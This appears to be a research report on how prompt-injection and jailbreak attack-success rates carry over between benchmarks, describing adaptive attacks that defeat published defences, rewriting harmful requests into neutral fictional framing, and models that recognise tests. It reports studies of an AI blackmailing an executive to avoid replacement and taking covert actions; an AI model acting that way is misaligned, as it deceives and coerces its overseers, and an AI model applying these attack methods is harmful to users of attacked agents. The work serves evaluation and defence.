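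Adding test cases makes it easier to tell models apart, but it takes many of them. To have an 80% chance of distinguishing a model with a true attack-success rate of 0.5% from one with a rate of 2%, a tester needs about 860 independent attempts on each. Stronger or more varied attacks can help more. When Wang and colleagues used a single template in their jailbreak test, 11 of 22 models refused every request, and the test's correlation with AgentHarm was +0.50. With three templates, no model refused every request, and the correlation rose to +0.72.

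The most obvious prediction, that models should rank similarly on InjecAgent and AgentDojo, remains untested. Both benchmarks measure resistance to instructions hidden in a tool's output. Wang and colleagues had AgentDojo results for only five models, too few to test the prediction. Li and colleagues had results for twelve, but floor effects kept InjecAgent from separating ten of them, and it is unclear whether higher values in the AgentDojo column mean more or less resistance.

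### Suites within one benchmark

Rankings agreed much better within AgentDojo. Li and colleagues compared its banking, Slack, travel and workspace suites and found tau values from 0.76 to 0.92. Ignoring ties, that means 88% to 96% of pairs of models kept the same order from one suite to another. The possible reversal doesn't affect this result, because reversing every suite's scores leaves the correlations between them unchanged. For the same reason, the agreement can't confirm that the three models at 100% were really that vulnerable, although Li and colleagues cite it as confirmation.

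These suites have different tools, user tasks and attacker's goals, but they share a design, a scoring method and a way of delivering the attack. When Sakib and colleagues kept the four suites but moved the attacker's text into the tool's description, tau was only about 0.10. The two studies tested different sets of models, so the numbers aren't strictly comparable, but they suggest that rankings hold up much better when the office tasks change than when the delivery method does. The wide spread of scores also helped keep the ranking stable across the suites, since models with rates as far apart as 40% and 100% are unlikely to swap places by chance.

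Workspace Plus was the exception, with a tau of about 0.38 against the other suites. Li and colleagues attribute the low figure to the small panel, since only five models completed the suite. Its tasks are probably not the cause, because according to the Inspect guide it contains all the workspace tasks and adds only two user tasks and one attacker's goal.

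## How often does a near-zero rate survive an attacker who adapts?

Most of the suites compared so far use static attacks, but a real attacker can see that an attempt has failed and change it. When researchers retested defences with attacks that adapt, most of the near-zero rates rose to between 30% and 100%. The main exceptions are defences that limit what an agent can do.

### An average and a worst case

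Let $p(s,a)$ be the probability that attack $a$ succeeds in scenario $s$. A static suite with $n$ scenarios and $m$ fixed attacks estimates an average:

$$\text{ASR}_{\text{static}} = \frac{1}{nm}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sum_{j=1}^{m} p(s_i,a_j)$$

An adaptive attacker searches each scenario for the attack that works best. If $A_B$ is the set of attacks within reach of a budget of $B$ queries, the search approaches

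$$\text{ASR}_{\text{worst}}(B) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\max_{a\in A_B} p(s_i,a)$$

A search can miss the best attack, so one adaptive test may give a figure well below this worst case. (Repeating a good attack raises the rate further, as with any attempt budget.)

Suppose a suite runs 100 fixed attacks on a scenario. If each attack succeeds 1% of the time, the published average and the highest success rate are both 1%. If one attack always succeeds and the other 99 never do, the published average is still 1%, but the highest success rate is 100%. Attacks the suite doesn't test may also work better than any of the 100.

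Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) ran a contest with more than 500 participants, reported in *The Attacker Moves Second*. One target was GPT-5 Mini with spotlighting, a defence that marks off part of the text to help the model tell instructions from data. Fewer than 1% of submissions against it succeeded, but at least one person succeeded in each of the contest's 29 scenarios, including this one, across various models and defences.

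### Twelve defences retested

Nasr and colleagues retested 12 published defences, most of which had near-zero attack-success rates in their original papers. For each defence, they chose the attack they thought most likely to work and deliberately set no limit on computing power. On HarmBench, their attacks succeeded 98% of the time against one jailbreak defence and 100% against another. On AgentDojo, the attack-success rate against Meta-SecAlign, a model trained to ignore injected instructions, rose from a reported 2% to 96%.

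The most detailed results cover 80 AgentDojo cases. Nasr and colleagues tested four models, each with no added defence and with each of seven defences in turn, for a total of 32 combinations. They measured each combination first with a standard fixed attack and then with an automated search of up to 800 queries per case. The combinations are grouped here by their attack-success rate under the fixed attack.

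| Rate with the fixed attack | Combinations | Range after the search | Median after the search |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–1% | 14 | 47–99% | 71% |
| 4–35% | 18 | 82–100% | 95% |

The search usually did less well against combinations with near-zero static rates. But a near-zero static rate did not predict a low adaptive rate, since even the most resistant combination reached 47%.

Eight of the 14 near-zero results involve GPT-5 Mini, so the 14 are not independent. The fixed attack failed every time against that model, with or without an added defence. After the search, the attack's success rate was 75% with no added defence and between 47% and 81% with one. The zeros in the static test were therefore a floor effect that hid which defences helped.

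### A weaker attacker

Nasr and colleagues gave their attackers a lot of help. When the defence was a detector, for example, the search could use the detector's confidence score, which real attackers would rarely have.

A weaker attacker still raises some near-zero rates. In *AutoDojo*, Ma, Li and colleagues (2026) had a language model revise each injection over six rounds. The model's only feedback was the number of successful attempts, and it was not told which defence it faced. They tested ten defences on five models, using AgentDojo and a related benchmark.

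The clearest case is PIGuard, a classifier that screens what an agent reads. On GPT-4o-mini, the attack-success rate against PIGuard rose from 0.0% with AgentDojo's fixed attack to 28.0% with the adaptive one, while on Gemini-2.5-Flash it rose from 0.0% to 4.6%. In the tests by Nasr and colleagues, the rate rose from 0% or 1% to between 49% and 71%, depending on the model. Near-zero static rates were thus followed by adaptive rates from 4.6% to 71%. The budget explains only part of that spread, since the models also differed.

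The attacker in AutoDojo also had a harder job. It had to choose one text that would work for several user requests, because a real attacker often doesn't know what the user will ask. Its search therefore approaches

$$\max_{a\in A_B}\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} p(s_i,a)$$

which is never higher than the worst-case rate above. Suppose one text works only for the first of two requests and another only for the second. An attacker who can tailor the text succeeds on both requests, and one who has to choose a single text succeeds on half. Ma and colleagues also required the final text to differ from the existing attacks it started from, so their adaptive rate was sometimes lower than the static one.

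Knowing how a defence works helps an attacker, but attacks can often succeed without that knowledge. MELON is a defence that runs the agent a second time with a different request and compares the tool calls. On Llama-3.3-70B, the search by Nasr and colleagues succeeded 76% of the time without knowledge of MELON and 95% with full knowledge.

How far the rate rises also depends on what the user asks for. With PIGuard on GPT-4o-mini, the adaptive attacker succeeded 17.3% of the time when the user specified the whole task, such as changing an address to a stated one. The rate was 54.2% when the user let a document determine the actions, as in a request to do everything on a to-do list. For a target suite containing only such open-ended requests, the expected rate is about twice the overall rate of 28.0%.

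### PromptArmor's zero

PromptArmor passes the material an agent is about to read to a second language model, which looks for injected instructions and deletes them. In *PromptArmor*, Shi, Zhu and colleagues (2025) tested it on AgentDojo's 629 attacked cases with four fixed attacks, and counted a case as a success for the attacker if any of the four worked. At least one attack worked in 54.5% of cases without the defence and in 0.00% with GPT-4.1 as the second model. The rule of three gives an upper bound of about 0.5% on the success rate for attacks of the same kind.

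Shi and colleagues also ran an adaptive test. They directed an automated search at an agent defended by PromptArmor and kept the five best attack templates, which succeeded in 0.34% of cases. Against an undefended agent, the same five templates succeeded in only 37.0% of cases, compared with 70.5% for templates from a search directed at that agent and 54.5% for the original fixed attacks. The search against PromptArmor seems to have found only weak attacks, so the 0.34% is poor evidence about the worst case.

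*Indirect Prompt Injections* (Bhagwatkar, Kasa and colleagues, 2025) later retested PromptArmor on AgentDojo's Slack suite and got a very different result. The test had three stages, and moved to the next stage only when the previous one had failed. The paper also tested its own defence, the Sanitizer, in the same way. The Sanitizer uses a language model to rewrite each tool output without the suspicious parts.

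| Stage | Added to PromptArmor's ASR | Added to the Sanitizer's ASR |
|---|---|---|
| An existing fixed attack | 8.0 | 0.0 |
| Seven new fixed templates | 64.0 | 12.5 |
| Ten rounds of revision by a language model that knows the defence | 3.5 | 17.5 |
| Total | 75.5% | 30.0% |

Most of PromptArmor's failures came at the second stage, in which nobody revised an attack in response to the system, so a static suite with better attacks would have exposed them. More than half of the Sanitizer's failures came at the adaptive stage.

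The first row calls for caution. The fixed attack succeeded 8.0% of the time here, but Shi and colleagues had included it among their four attacks and reported no successes with GPT-4.1. Bhagwatkar and colleagues say they could not fully reproduce the published results of several rival defences, including PromptArmor. Their version of PromptArmor may have been weaker than the original, which could have inflated the success rates in the later stages too. They were also comparing it with their own product. However, they reported that attack success against that product rose from 0% to 30%. It had scored 0% on the whole of AgentDojo with the usual fixed attack, which they took as a sign that the benchmark's attacks were too weak.

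### How much depends on the attacker

A test described as adaptive may still be easy to pass. *SecOPD* (Peng, Lian et al., 2026) compares several attacks on SEP, a benchmark in which a model must carry out a text task and ignore an instruction placed in the data. The three defences in the table below are versions of Qwen3.6-27B, an open model, each trained differently.

| Training | Fixed attack, AgentDojo | Fixed attacks, SEP | Basic adaptive attack, SEP | Strong adaptive attack, SEP |
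|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta-SecAlign | 5.5% | 28.9% | 5.5% | 94.0% |
| GRPO | 0.7% | 15.0% | 2.3% | 61.2% |
| SecOPD | 4.7% | 1.3% | 0.2% | 9.0% |

The basic adaptive attack adapts only to the format in which the model receives its text. It did worse than the fixed attacks, which counted as successful if any of six worked. The strong attack, PISmith, trains a separate attacking model against each target and then gets ten tries at each of 1,024 examples. Testing with only the basic adaptive attack would have made Meta-SecAlign look robust.

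The table also includes a forecast across suites that would have gone badly wrong. The model trained with GRPO, a method that rewards or penalises each answer as a whole, had the lowest rate on AgentDojo, at 0.7%. On SEP, the strong attacker succeeded against it 61.2% of the time. SecOPD's AgentDojo rate was almost seven times as high, but the strong attacker succeeded against it far less often. (The suites differ in their tasks as well as their attacks, so adaptation does not explain the whole reversal.)

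Attackers with equal budgets can also get different results. Ma and colleagues gave four earlier adaptive attacks the same number of runs as their own attack, AutoDojo. Against PIGuard on GPT-4o-mini, the best of the four succeeded 18.1% of the time, compared with 28.0% for AutoDojo. With no defence, the figures were 23.1% and 52.4%.

OpenAI has reported an even larger gap between attackers. It trained a model called GPT-Red to attack other models, alongside a set of defending models. According to Help Net Security's *GPT-Red beat human red teamers on a prompt injection test*, OpenAI tested GPT-Red on GPT-5.1 in a replica of the arena from Dziemian and colleagues, using scenarios GPT-Red had not trained on. GPT-Red succeeded in 84% of them. Human red-teamers succeeded in 13%, according to SiliconANGLE (2026) and The Decoder's *OpenAI is now using AI to attack its own AI*. A forecaster who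 took the human result as GPT-5.1's worst case would have underestimated GPT-Red's success rate by a factor of more than six.

In the study by Nasr and colleagues, human participants and an automated search attempted the same 29 scenarios. The search succeeded in 69% of them and the humans together in 100%. Only three people tried all 29. The best of them succeeded in 75%, and the other two did worse than the search. A human success rate therefore depends heavily on whether it measures one person or a group, and OpenAI's 13% would be less surprising if it measured individuals.

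Help Net Security reports that GPT-Red's direct prompt injections now succeed against GPT-5.6 Sol in 0.05% of attempts. GPT-Red is an adaptive attacker, but OpenAI had used it in that model's training. The rate is also an average over attempts, and a different attacker might find attacks that GPT-Red never tried.

### The retests as a base rate

The table below lists the main retests of defences whose attack-success rates started near zero, with the conditions each attacker worked under. The first column of rates comes from fixed attacks in the same study as the retest, except for PromptArmor's 0.00% in the fourth row, which Shi and colleagues originally reported.

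| Defence | Tested by | Fixed attacks | Retest | Budget | Did the attacker know the defence? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MELON, Gemini-2.5 Pro | Nasr and colleagues | 0% | 89% | 800 queries | Yes |
| PIGuard, Gemini-2.5 Pro | Nasr and colleagues | 0% | 71% | 800 queries | Saw its scores |
| PIGuard, GPT-4o-mini | Ma and colleagues | 0.0% | 28.0% | 6 rounds | No |
| PromptArmor | Bhagwatkar and colleagues | 0.00% | 75.5% | 7 templates, then 10 rounds | In the last stage |
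| Sanitizer | Bhagwatkar and colleagues | 0.0% | 30.0% | 7 templates, then 10 rounds | In the last stage |
| SecOPD | Peng and colleagues | 1.3% | 9.0% | Trained attacker, then 10 tries | Only through feedback |
| DRIFT, GPT-4o-mini | Ma and colleagues | 2.6% | 6.4% | 6 rounds | No |

Nasr and colleagues say that most of the 12 defences they tested, so at least seven, had near-zero published rates. PromptArmor and the Sanitizer bring the total to at least nine. None of the nine stayed below 10% in these retests. If they were a random sample of similar defences, the 95% Wilson interval for the share that stay below 10% would run from zero to 30%.

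The retested defences are not a random sample, though. Nasr and colleagues left out defences that fix an agent's plan before it reads any outside material, because their attack was bound to fail in most of the chosen scenarios. That was sensible for a study of attacks, but it excluded the defences most likely to survive. Publication probably has a similar effect, since researchers who fail to defeat a defence have less to write about. The retests also overlap. PIGuard appears in two of them and most use AgentDojo, so the nine failures are weaker evidence than failures in nine unrelated tests would be.

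Rivalry is a weaker objection than it might seem, because some of the researchers were reporting the failure of their own earlier work. Sizhe Chen and David Wagner of the SecOPD team had also helped to create Meta-SecAlign, and Chaowei Xiao and Ning Zhang of the AutoDojo team had worked on PIGuard. They still had some incentive to find these failures, because both teams had a newer defence to compare with the old one.

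Whether the budgets are realistic depends on the attacker a forecaster has in mind. In each of the 32 combinations tested by Nasr and colleagues, at least half of the successful searches found a working attack within 110 queries, well below the 800-query budget. An attacker who can buy the same product could make that many attempts on a private copy, but one who has to send each attempt to a stranger's agent, and can't see why it failed, might never make that many. AutoDojo's attacker is closer to this second situation, although it still had a count of its successes after every round.

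A near-zero attack-success rate on a static suite is weak evidence that the rate will be near zero on an adaptive one if the defence works by recognising suspicious text. The results above support a forecast in the tens of percent for a capable attacker, with a wide range around it. They are less useful for forecasting rates on today's leading models without added defences, because the retests mostly used older or smaller models.

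### Defences that limit what an agent can do

The defences that held up best do not depend entirely on recognising an attack. Progent and DRIFT restrict an agent's tool calls to those that fit the user's request. CaMeL and ROPE track where information came from, so that untrusted text cannot supply the details of an important action. If such a rule forbids the action the attacker wants, $p(s,a)$ is zero for every attack $a$, so the maximum is also zero for any budget.

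In practice the rates were low but not always zero. Ma and colleagues divided AgentDojo's tasks into three groups by how much the user had left open, and the rates for Progent, DRIFT and ROPE stayed at or below 11% in every group. They describe CaMeL as the most effective defence overall. DRIFT's rate more than doubled on GPT-4o-mini, from 2.6% to 6.4%. An attacker can also try to deceive the language model that DRIFT uses to judge whether an instruction conflicts with the user's task. CaMeL and ROPE can fail if their rules are too loose.

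The evidence that near-zero rates survive is weaker than the evidence that they fail. AutoDojo's attacker had only six rounds, and some of the researchers behind AutoDojo had also created DRIFT and ROPE. Nasr and colleagues suggest testing such defences on tasks where the agent's next step depends on what it reads. An independent test of that kind with a budget of 800 queries would be more informative than another score of zero against static attacks.

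The restrictions also stop agents from doing some of their work. With no attacker present, DRIFT lowered the share of tasks that Claude Haiku 4.5 completed from 70.2% to 45.6%. CaMeL lowered task completion more than any other defence on four of the five models, while Progent and ROPE lowered it by at most seven percentage points. When a user asks an agent to do everything on a to-do list, Progent and DRIFT often allow it only to read, so the agent resists the attack partly because it can't do what the user asked.

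A forecaster can rely on such a result more than on a detector's score when predicting the rate on another suite, provided that the attacker there needs an action the rules forbid. An attacker who only wants the agent to give its user false information may not need a forbidden action, and a low rate on AgentDojo would then be a poor guide to the rate on the new suite.

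## Why can a score improve while behaviour elsewhere does not?

If a model becomes harder to attack in general, its attack-success rate should fall on every benchmark. But the rate on one benchmark can also fall for reasons that don't apply to others. The model may have been trained on that benchmark's attacks, it may refuse requests because they contain alarming words rather than because their aims are harmful, it may be too weak to finish what the attacker wants, or it may behave differently because it detects that it is being tested.

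### Training on the test

Public benchmarks can enter a model's training in several ways. Developers train models on text from the web, which includes the benchmarks and papers that quote them. They also build safety training data from public collections of harmful requests that many benchmarks also draw on. *PsychoSafe* (2026), which trains models to refuse in a psychologically informed way, found 37 of the 440 base prompts from SORRY-Bench, a refusal benchmark, in its training data and dropped them from the test. Developers may also deliberately train on a family of attacks, as OpenAI did when it used GPT-Red to train GPT-5.6 Sol.

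A model that has only memorised a refusal to one prompt is no safer against other prompts. A model trained on one family of attacks may resist new attacks from that family but remain vulnerable to others. Removing exact copies of training prompts from a test fixes the first problem but not the second.

The best-known check for memorisation is GSM1k, a set of about 1,200 new maths problems that match the public GSM8K set in style and difficulty (Zhang, Da and colleagues, 2024, *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*). Some models scored up to 8 percentage points lower on the new problems, and the drop tended to be larger for models that were more likely to reproduce GSM8K problems. The leading models showed little or no drop.

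A safety suite is harder to copy in this way, because nobody can measure the difficulty of a jailbreak by giving it to people to solve. Testers can instead compare the model with a control, an older model trained before the public suite came out. Suppose an invented model's attack-success rate is 1% on the public suite and 8% on a new one, and the control's rates are 10% and 25%. On the logit scale, the control moved up by 1.1 and the model by 2.2. Had the model moved only as far as the control, its rate on the new suite would have been about 3%. The rest of the rise is what training on the public suite would produce. (One control isn't enough in practice, since a change of suite often affects models differently.)

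Recent safety studies only partly follow this design. *AgentDyn* (2026) introduces a newer suite for agents. Meta-SecAlign's attack-success rate was 9.0% on this suite, compared with 1.9% on AgentDojo. *AgentDyn* attributes the rise to stronger attacks. Familiarity with AgentDojo's style of attack could also have contributed, and two rates for one model are not enough to distinguish these explanations.

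Most of the other evidence concerns filters that screen a model's inputs. *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (Young, 2025) tested ten such filters on 1,300 public prompts and 145 new ones. Alibaba's Qwen3Guard-8B fell from 91.0% accuracy on the public prompts to 33.8% on the new ones, while IBM's Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B lost only 6.5 points. Young suggests that the filters had been trained on the public prompts.

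That may be right, but the two sets differ in other ways. Many of the new prompts present harmful requests as research or business, which the filters might handle poorly even if they had never been trained on a benchmark. The public set also had 600 harmless prompts, while the new set had only ten, so a filter that approved everything would have scored 46% on the public set and 7% on the new one. The gap therefore partly reflects how readily each filter blocks a prompt.

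*GuardNet* (2026) reports an even larger drop. A detector from ProtectAI scored 1.000 on a test set that overlapped with public data and 0.000 on 200 prompts from another benchmark, JailbreakBench. *GuardNet* treats this as evidence of memorisation. But the detector was built to find prompt injections, and the JailbreakBench prompts are plain requests, half of them harmful, so it could have missed the harmful ones even if it had memorised nothing.

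#### Leaving out a whole dataset

*When Benchmarks Lie* (Fomin, 2026) reports a cleaner experiment. Fomin, who works for the AI security company Zenity, trained detectors on 18 datasets of malicious and harmless prompts and scored them by AUC, the probability that a detector rates a random malicious prompt as more suspicious than a random harmless one. When every dataset contributed to both training and testing, the AUC was 0.996. When Fomin left each dataset out of training in turn and tested on it, the AUC was 0.912. The detectors therefore ranked 8.8% of malicious-harmless pairs in the wrong order, up from 0.4%.

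The detectors had partly learned to recognise datasets. Six of the 17 datasets in the main results were entirely malicious and five entirely harmless, so a detector that recognised a prompt's source could often classify it correctly. A separate classifier identified the source dataset 96.6% of the time. The problem also affected datasets that contained both kinds of prompt. On one of these, accuracy was 25.4 points lower when the detector hadn't trained on any prompts from that dataset.

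Fomin also tested the detectors on the official test sets that come with some of the datasets. The detectors had never seen these prompts, but the AUC was 0.997 because the prompts resembled the training prompts from the same source. This limits what we can learn from a private test set. AgentHarm's private tasks share the public tasks' design, so a model trained on that design could do well on both.

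These results describe detectors, and an AUC can't be converted directly into a model's attack-success rate. *PsychoSafe* reports results for a model itself. Fine-tuning improved the model's refusals on prompts like those in its training data, but its refusal rate on 200 unsafe prompts from XSTest, another refusal benchmark, fell from 59.0% to 17.0%.

Training a model on the source suite makes the forecast attack-success rate for the target suite too low, unless the target uses the same attacks. A forecaster can't work out the size of the error from the public score alone. That requires results on an attack family that the developer left out of training, or on newly written attacks, and even a few dozen of those can reveal a large gap.

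### Alarming words and harmful aims

A model may do well on a suite whose prompts it has never seen because they are easy to recognise. Many requests in public benchmarks state their criminal purpose outright, which a real criminal would have good reason to avoid. *Intent Laundering* (Golchin and Wetter, 2026) tested how much models depend on such wording. Golchin and Wetter work for Labelbox, which supplies AI training data.

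GPT-5.1 rewrote requests from three benchmarks without the alarming words, and ten models, including Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Sonnet 3.7 or 4, were tested on both versions. Here are the average attack-success rates with one rewrite per request.

| Source of requests | Number of requests | Original wording | Rewritten |
|---|---|---|---|
| AdvBench | 207 | 3.86% | 87.54% |
| HarmBench | 200 | 10.55% | 79.10% |
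| StrongREJECT | 288 | 3.54% | 88.06% |

GPT-4o complied with none of the AdvBench requests in their original wording, so the rule of three gives an upper bound of 1.4% on the attack-success rate. After the requests were rewritten, the rate was 81%.

The original rates also did not predict which models would have the lowest rates after the rewriting. On HarmBench, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash had the lowest rate with the original wording, at 0.5% each, and the two highest rates afterwards, at 89% and 83%. Across the ten models, the Spearman correlation between the two sets of rates is about −0.1 on HarmBench and 0.2 on AdvBench, and either could be due to chance.

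#### Can the judge explain the rise?

GPT-5.1 also served as the judge. It counted a rewritten request as a success only if the answer was both unsafe and usable in the real world, but an original request needed only an unsafe answer. The stricter rule for rewritten requests tends to make the reported rise smaller. Golchin and Wetter checked the judge against the majority view of three human experts on 100 responses, and it agreed on safety 90% of the time and on practicality 94%.

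These figures are weaker evidence of the judge's accuracy than they seem. Most responses to the rewritten requests were unsafe, so a judge that called every response unsafe might also have agreed with the experts most of the time. Any two experts agreed on practicality only 77% of the time, which suggests it is often unclear whether an answer about an invented setting would work in reality.

Even so, the judge's mistakes can't explain much of the rise. Suppose the judge caught every real success but also counted half of all failures as successes. Correcting for this would lower the AdvBench rate from 87.54% to 75%, still about twenty times the original rate.

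#### Two changes at once

The cause of the rise is less clear, because the rewriting both replaced alarming words with neutral ones and moved the request into a fictional setting, such as a game. Fictional settings are themselves a familiar type of jailbreak. Models might have refused the same neutral words in a realistic setting, or complied with the alarming words in a fictional one.

Testing all four combinations of wording and setting would separate the two effects, but the study reports only the original requests and the requests with both changes. It therefore shows that a low rate on these benchmarks doesn't carry over to disguised requests, but it doesn't show that models respond only to words. The first finding is enough for many forecasts, because an attacker can also change both the wording and the setting.

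Another test is whether a model also refuses harmless requests that sound dangerous, as it would be expected to if it were reacting to alarming words. XSTest includes such requests for this reason. When *PsychoSafe* gave the original model a special prompt instead of fine-tuning it, refusals of unsafe requests rose from 59.0% to 78.5%, but refusals of safe ones also rose, from 13.2% to 24.0%. Part of the gain therefore came from the model becoming more cautious in general.

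Golchin and Wetter also found that many benchmark requests are near copies. Removing these left only 207 of AdvBench's 520 requests. A tester who saw no successful attacks across all 520 might claim an upper bound of 0.6% on the attack-success rate, but for new requests the 1.4% bound from 207 is more realistic.

Models can also recognise a prompt injection by its wording. In 2024, Zhan and colleagues added a line to reinforce InjecAgent's attacks, which made them more effective against almost every agent. Bhagwatkar and colleagues later tested newer models and found the reinforced attacks less effective than the plain ones. They suggest that the reinforced attacks look too malicious. The line had been public for some time by then, so the newer models may also have trained on it.

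If a model relies on alarming words to recognise harmful requests, and the source benchmark's requests are blunter than the target's, the forecast of the target's attack-success rate will be too low. If the two benchmarks are equally blunt, this reliance need not cause any error. A forecaster can estimate the effect by rewriting a sample of the source requests in the target's style, having people check that their aim has not changed, and testing the model again.

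### Agents too weak to finish the attack

An agent that has fallen for an injection must still carry out the attacker's task to harm a user, and some agents can't. *WASP* (Evtimov, Zharmagambetov et al., 2025) measures the two stages separately. In its 84 cases, an agent works on copies of GitLab, a site for managing software projects, and Reddit, a discussion site. The attacker controls only what an ordinary user could post.

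A language model reads the agent's reasoning and actions and decides whether the attack diverted the agent from the user's task. A program then checks the final state of the site to see whether the attacker's goal was met. Here are five of the systems tested. "User's task" is the share of user tasks completed despite the attack.

| Agent | Diverted | Attacker's goal met | User's task |
|---|---|---|---|
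| OpenAI o1, calling tools | 85.7% | 16.7% | 70.2% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, using a desktop | 58.3% | 6.0% | 56.0% |
| GPT-4o, with text and screenshots | 42.9% | 3.6% | 69.0% |
| GPT-4o-mini, with text | 34.5% | 2.4% | 75.0% |
| GPT-4o-mini, calling tools | 53.6% | 0.0% | 29.8% |

The last two rows use the same model. The version that called tools completed no attacks, so it was perfectly safe by the usual measure. But attacks diverted it more often than they diverted the other version, and it completed far fewer of its user's tasks. Evtimov and colleagues call this "security through incompetence".

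If an attack has to divert the agent before it can succeed, the attack-success rate is a product:

$$\text{ASR} = P(\text{diverted}) \times P(\text{goal met} \mid \text{diverted})$$

Once diverted, o1 finished the attacker's task in 14 of 72 cases, or 19%. Suppose a successor is diverted only half as often but finishes the attacker's task 80% of the time once diverted. Its attack-success rate would be 34%, about twice o1's, even though it is harder to divert. A more capable model can therefore score worse, and Debenedetti and colleagues had seen a similar pattern on AgentDojo.

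General ability does not fully explain the second factor. On the same two sites, the Claude agent completed 2% of ordinary tasks and text-only GPT-4o completed 19%, yet attacks succeeded more often against Claude (6.0% compared with 1.2%). With Anthropic's desktop software, Claude had to log in and find the page itself, and it often failed to keep track of where to start. The attacker's task may have depended less on these steps. All of these models date from early 2025 or before, so their completion rates are weak evidence about current agents.

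#### Attacks that the agent never reaches

An attack can also fail because the agent never reads it. *Untrusted Content Masking for Web Agents with Security Guarantees* (2026) points out that an agent could finish one of WASP's user tasks, posting a fixed comment on a GitLab issue, without reading the description that contained the injection. The paper replaced this task with one in which the right comment depends on the description. It also changed the issue's title, which had mentioned a "gentleman thief" and could have given the attack away.

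Limits on the length of a run have a similar effect. *Heads of Security* (2026) ended any AgentDojo or AgentDyn run that exceeded 12,288 tokens (pieces of words) and counted both the user's task and the attacker's as failed. It reduced the problem by excluding the AgentDojo tasks that could exceed the limit on the undefended model. But a defence that makes an agent wordier could still lower the attack-success rate by pushing more runs over the limit.

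In the extreme case, an agent has a low attack-success rate because it does nothing. Ma and colleagues chose not to test CaMeL on AgentDyn because each suite would have needed its own extensive set of rules. They cite earlier results for CaMeL on AgentDyn in which every model had an attack-success rate of zero but also completed no user tasks, with or without an attack. Those results are therefore not evidence of how a working version of CaMeL would perform.

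*Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* (2026) finds that fine-tuned models sometimes answer harmful questions incoherently, which makes verdicts on the safety of those answers unreliable. It recommends reading safety scores together with capability scores.

Counting every diversion as a success, even if the attack isn't completed, removes much of the problem. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026) uses this measure on WASP and reports a rate of zero for its defended agent. This is better evidence than a zero for completed attacks would be, since the agent also completed more of its tasks than the undefended version.

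If attacks on the source suite fail because the agent can't complete them, the forecast will be too low for a target with a more capable agent or simpler attacker goals. If the target's goals are harder, the forecast may be too high. WASP's two rates give a rough range for a more capable agent that is just as easily diverted. For o1, the range is 16.7% to 85.7%, which is wide but less misleading than either figure alone.

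#### When capability raises a safety score

Greater capability can also make a model look safer. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) asked how far safety benchmarks measure general ability. They scored 26 chat models on 12 capability tests and combined the results into the weighted total that best captured the differences between models, which accounted for 70.8% of the variation in the scores. They then computed the Spearman correlation between this total and the models' scores on each safety benchmark.

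MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena, which test whether answers match human preferences, had correlations of 0.79 and 0.62 with general capability. Capability tests had an average correlation of 0.68 with one another, so by this standard the two "alignment" tests were hardly distinct from capability tests. A developer could train a larger model, score higher on these two tests and present the gain as progress on safety, which Ren and colleagues call safetywashing.

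Neither test involves an attacker, so these correlations don't apply directly to attack-success rates. One shared ability also can't explain why so many of the safety benchmarks that Desai and colleagues later compared ranked models differently.

Greater capability can raise or lower an agent's attack-success rate, because a more capable agent may be better at spotting an injection and also better at carrying one out. The direction of the error therefore depends on the pair of suites. A forecaster with a panel of models can adjust for a capability score, as Wang and colleagues did, and check whether scores on the source suite still predict scores on the target suite.

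### Models that recognise a test

The last mechanism is that a model may detect that it is being tested and behave better than it would in real use. This can happen even if the suite's tasks have no flaws.

Models can often tell when they are being tested. Needham, Edkins and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, asked models whether transcripts came from tests or from real use. Gemini 2.5 Pro had an AUC of 0.83 at telling them apart, compared with 0.92 for people.

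There is also evidence that models behave differently when they recognise a test. In Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment* (Lynch, Wright and colleagues, 2025), Claude Opus 4 had the opportunity to blackmail an executive to avoid being replaced. It did so in 55.1% of the runs in which it stated that the scenario was real and in 6.5% of those in which it stated that it was being tested. This comparison doesn't show that recognising the test caused the difference, because the runs were grouped by the model's own statements. The model may have been more likely to call a run a test when it had other reasons not to blackmail the executive.

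In *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*, Schoen, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025) trained OpenAI's o3 not to take covert actions, such as hiding information from its user. The rate of these actions fell from 13% to 0.4%, but the training also made the model mention more often that it might be in a test. When the researchers edited these remarks out of the model's reasoning, covert actions became more common, so part of the improvement came from the model recognising that it might be in a test.

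None of these three studies measured an attack-success rate. In the last two, the model misbehaves without an attacker, so the results may not carry over to attacks. A model that recognises a test might refuse more, which would make a forecast of the attack-success rate in real use too low. But it might also comply more, because it concludes that the email account is fake and nobody will be hurt.

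Testers could measure how signs of a test affect attack-success rates by running the same scenarios in two versions, one with obvious signs, such as placeholder names and empty inboxes, and one without. If the rates differ, the more realistic version is the better basis for forecasting the rate in deployment. If they don't, the model may be ignoring the signs or may have recognised both versions as tests.

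## What do earlier model generations say about the next one?

A new model usually comes with results on only a few suites, but its predecessors may have results on many more. Forecasters can use those older results to estimate a base rate, meaning how often or by how much comparable past results differed between suites. System cards are the main source, because developers often print the previous models' attack-success rates beside the new one's.

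### The published rates

Anthropic's card for Claude Opus 5 (July 2026) covers four prompt-injection tests. The attack-success rate on the newer Gray Swan suite is the chance that at least one of 15 static attacks on a scenario succeeds. The rate on the other three tests is the share of all attempts that succeed. Gray Swan's automated attacker, Shade, makes 200 attempts per scenario in the coding and computer-use (operating a graphical interface) tests, and professional red-teamers make ten per scenario in the browser test.

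The table gives the rates with extended thinking on. Where a cell has two rates, the first is without added safeguards and the second is with them. Gray Swan's suite ran on Claude models without safeguards. The Sonnet 4.6 row comes from Anthropic's card for Sonnet 5 (June 2026).

| Model | Gray Swan | Coding | Computer use | Browser |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.6 | not comparable | 12.71% / 2.99% | 12.0% / 6.21% | 50.7% / 1.16% |
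| Opus 4.8 (May 2026) | 5.5% | 7.03% / 2.09% | 7.14% / 5.11% | 31.5% / 0.08% |
| Mythos 5 (June 2026) | 2.6% | 0.45% / 0.41% | 0.82% / 0.46% | 29.7% / 0% |
| Sonnet 5 (June 2026) | 5.9% | 0.31% / 0.09% | 2.25% / 1.46% | 0.93% / 0% |
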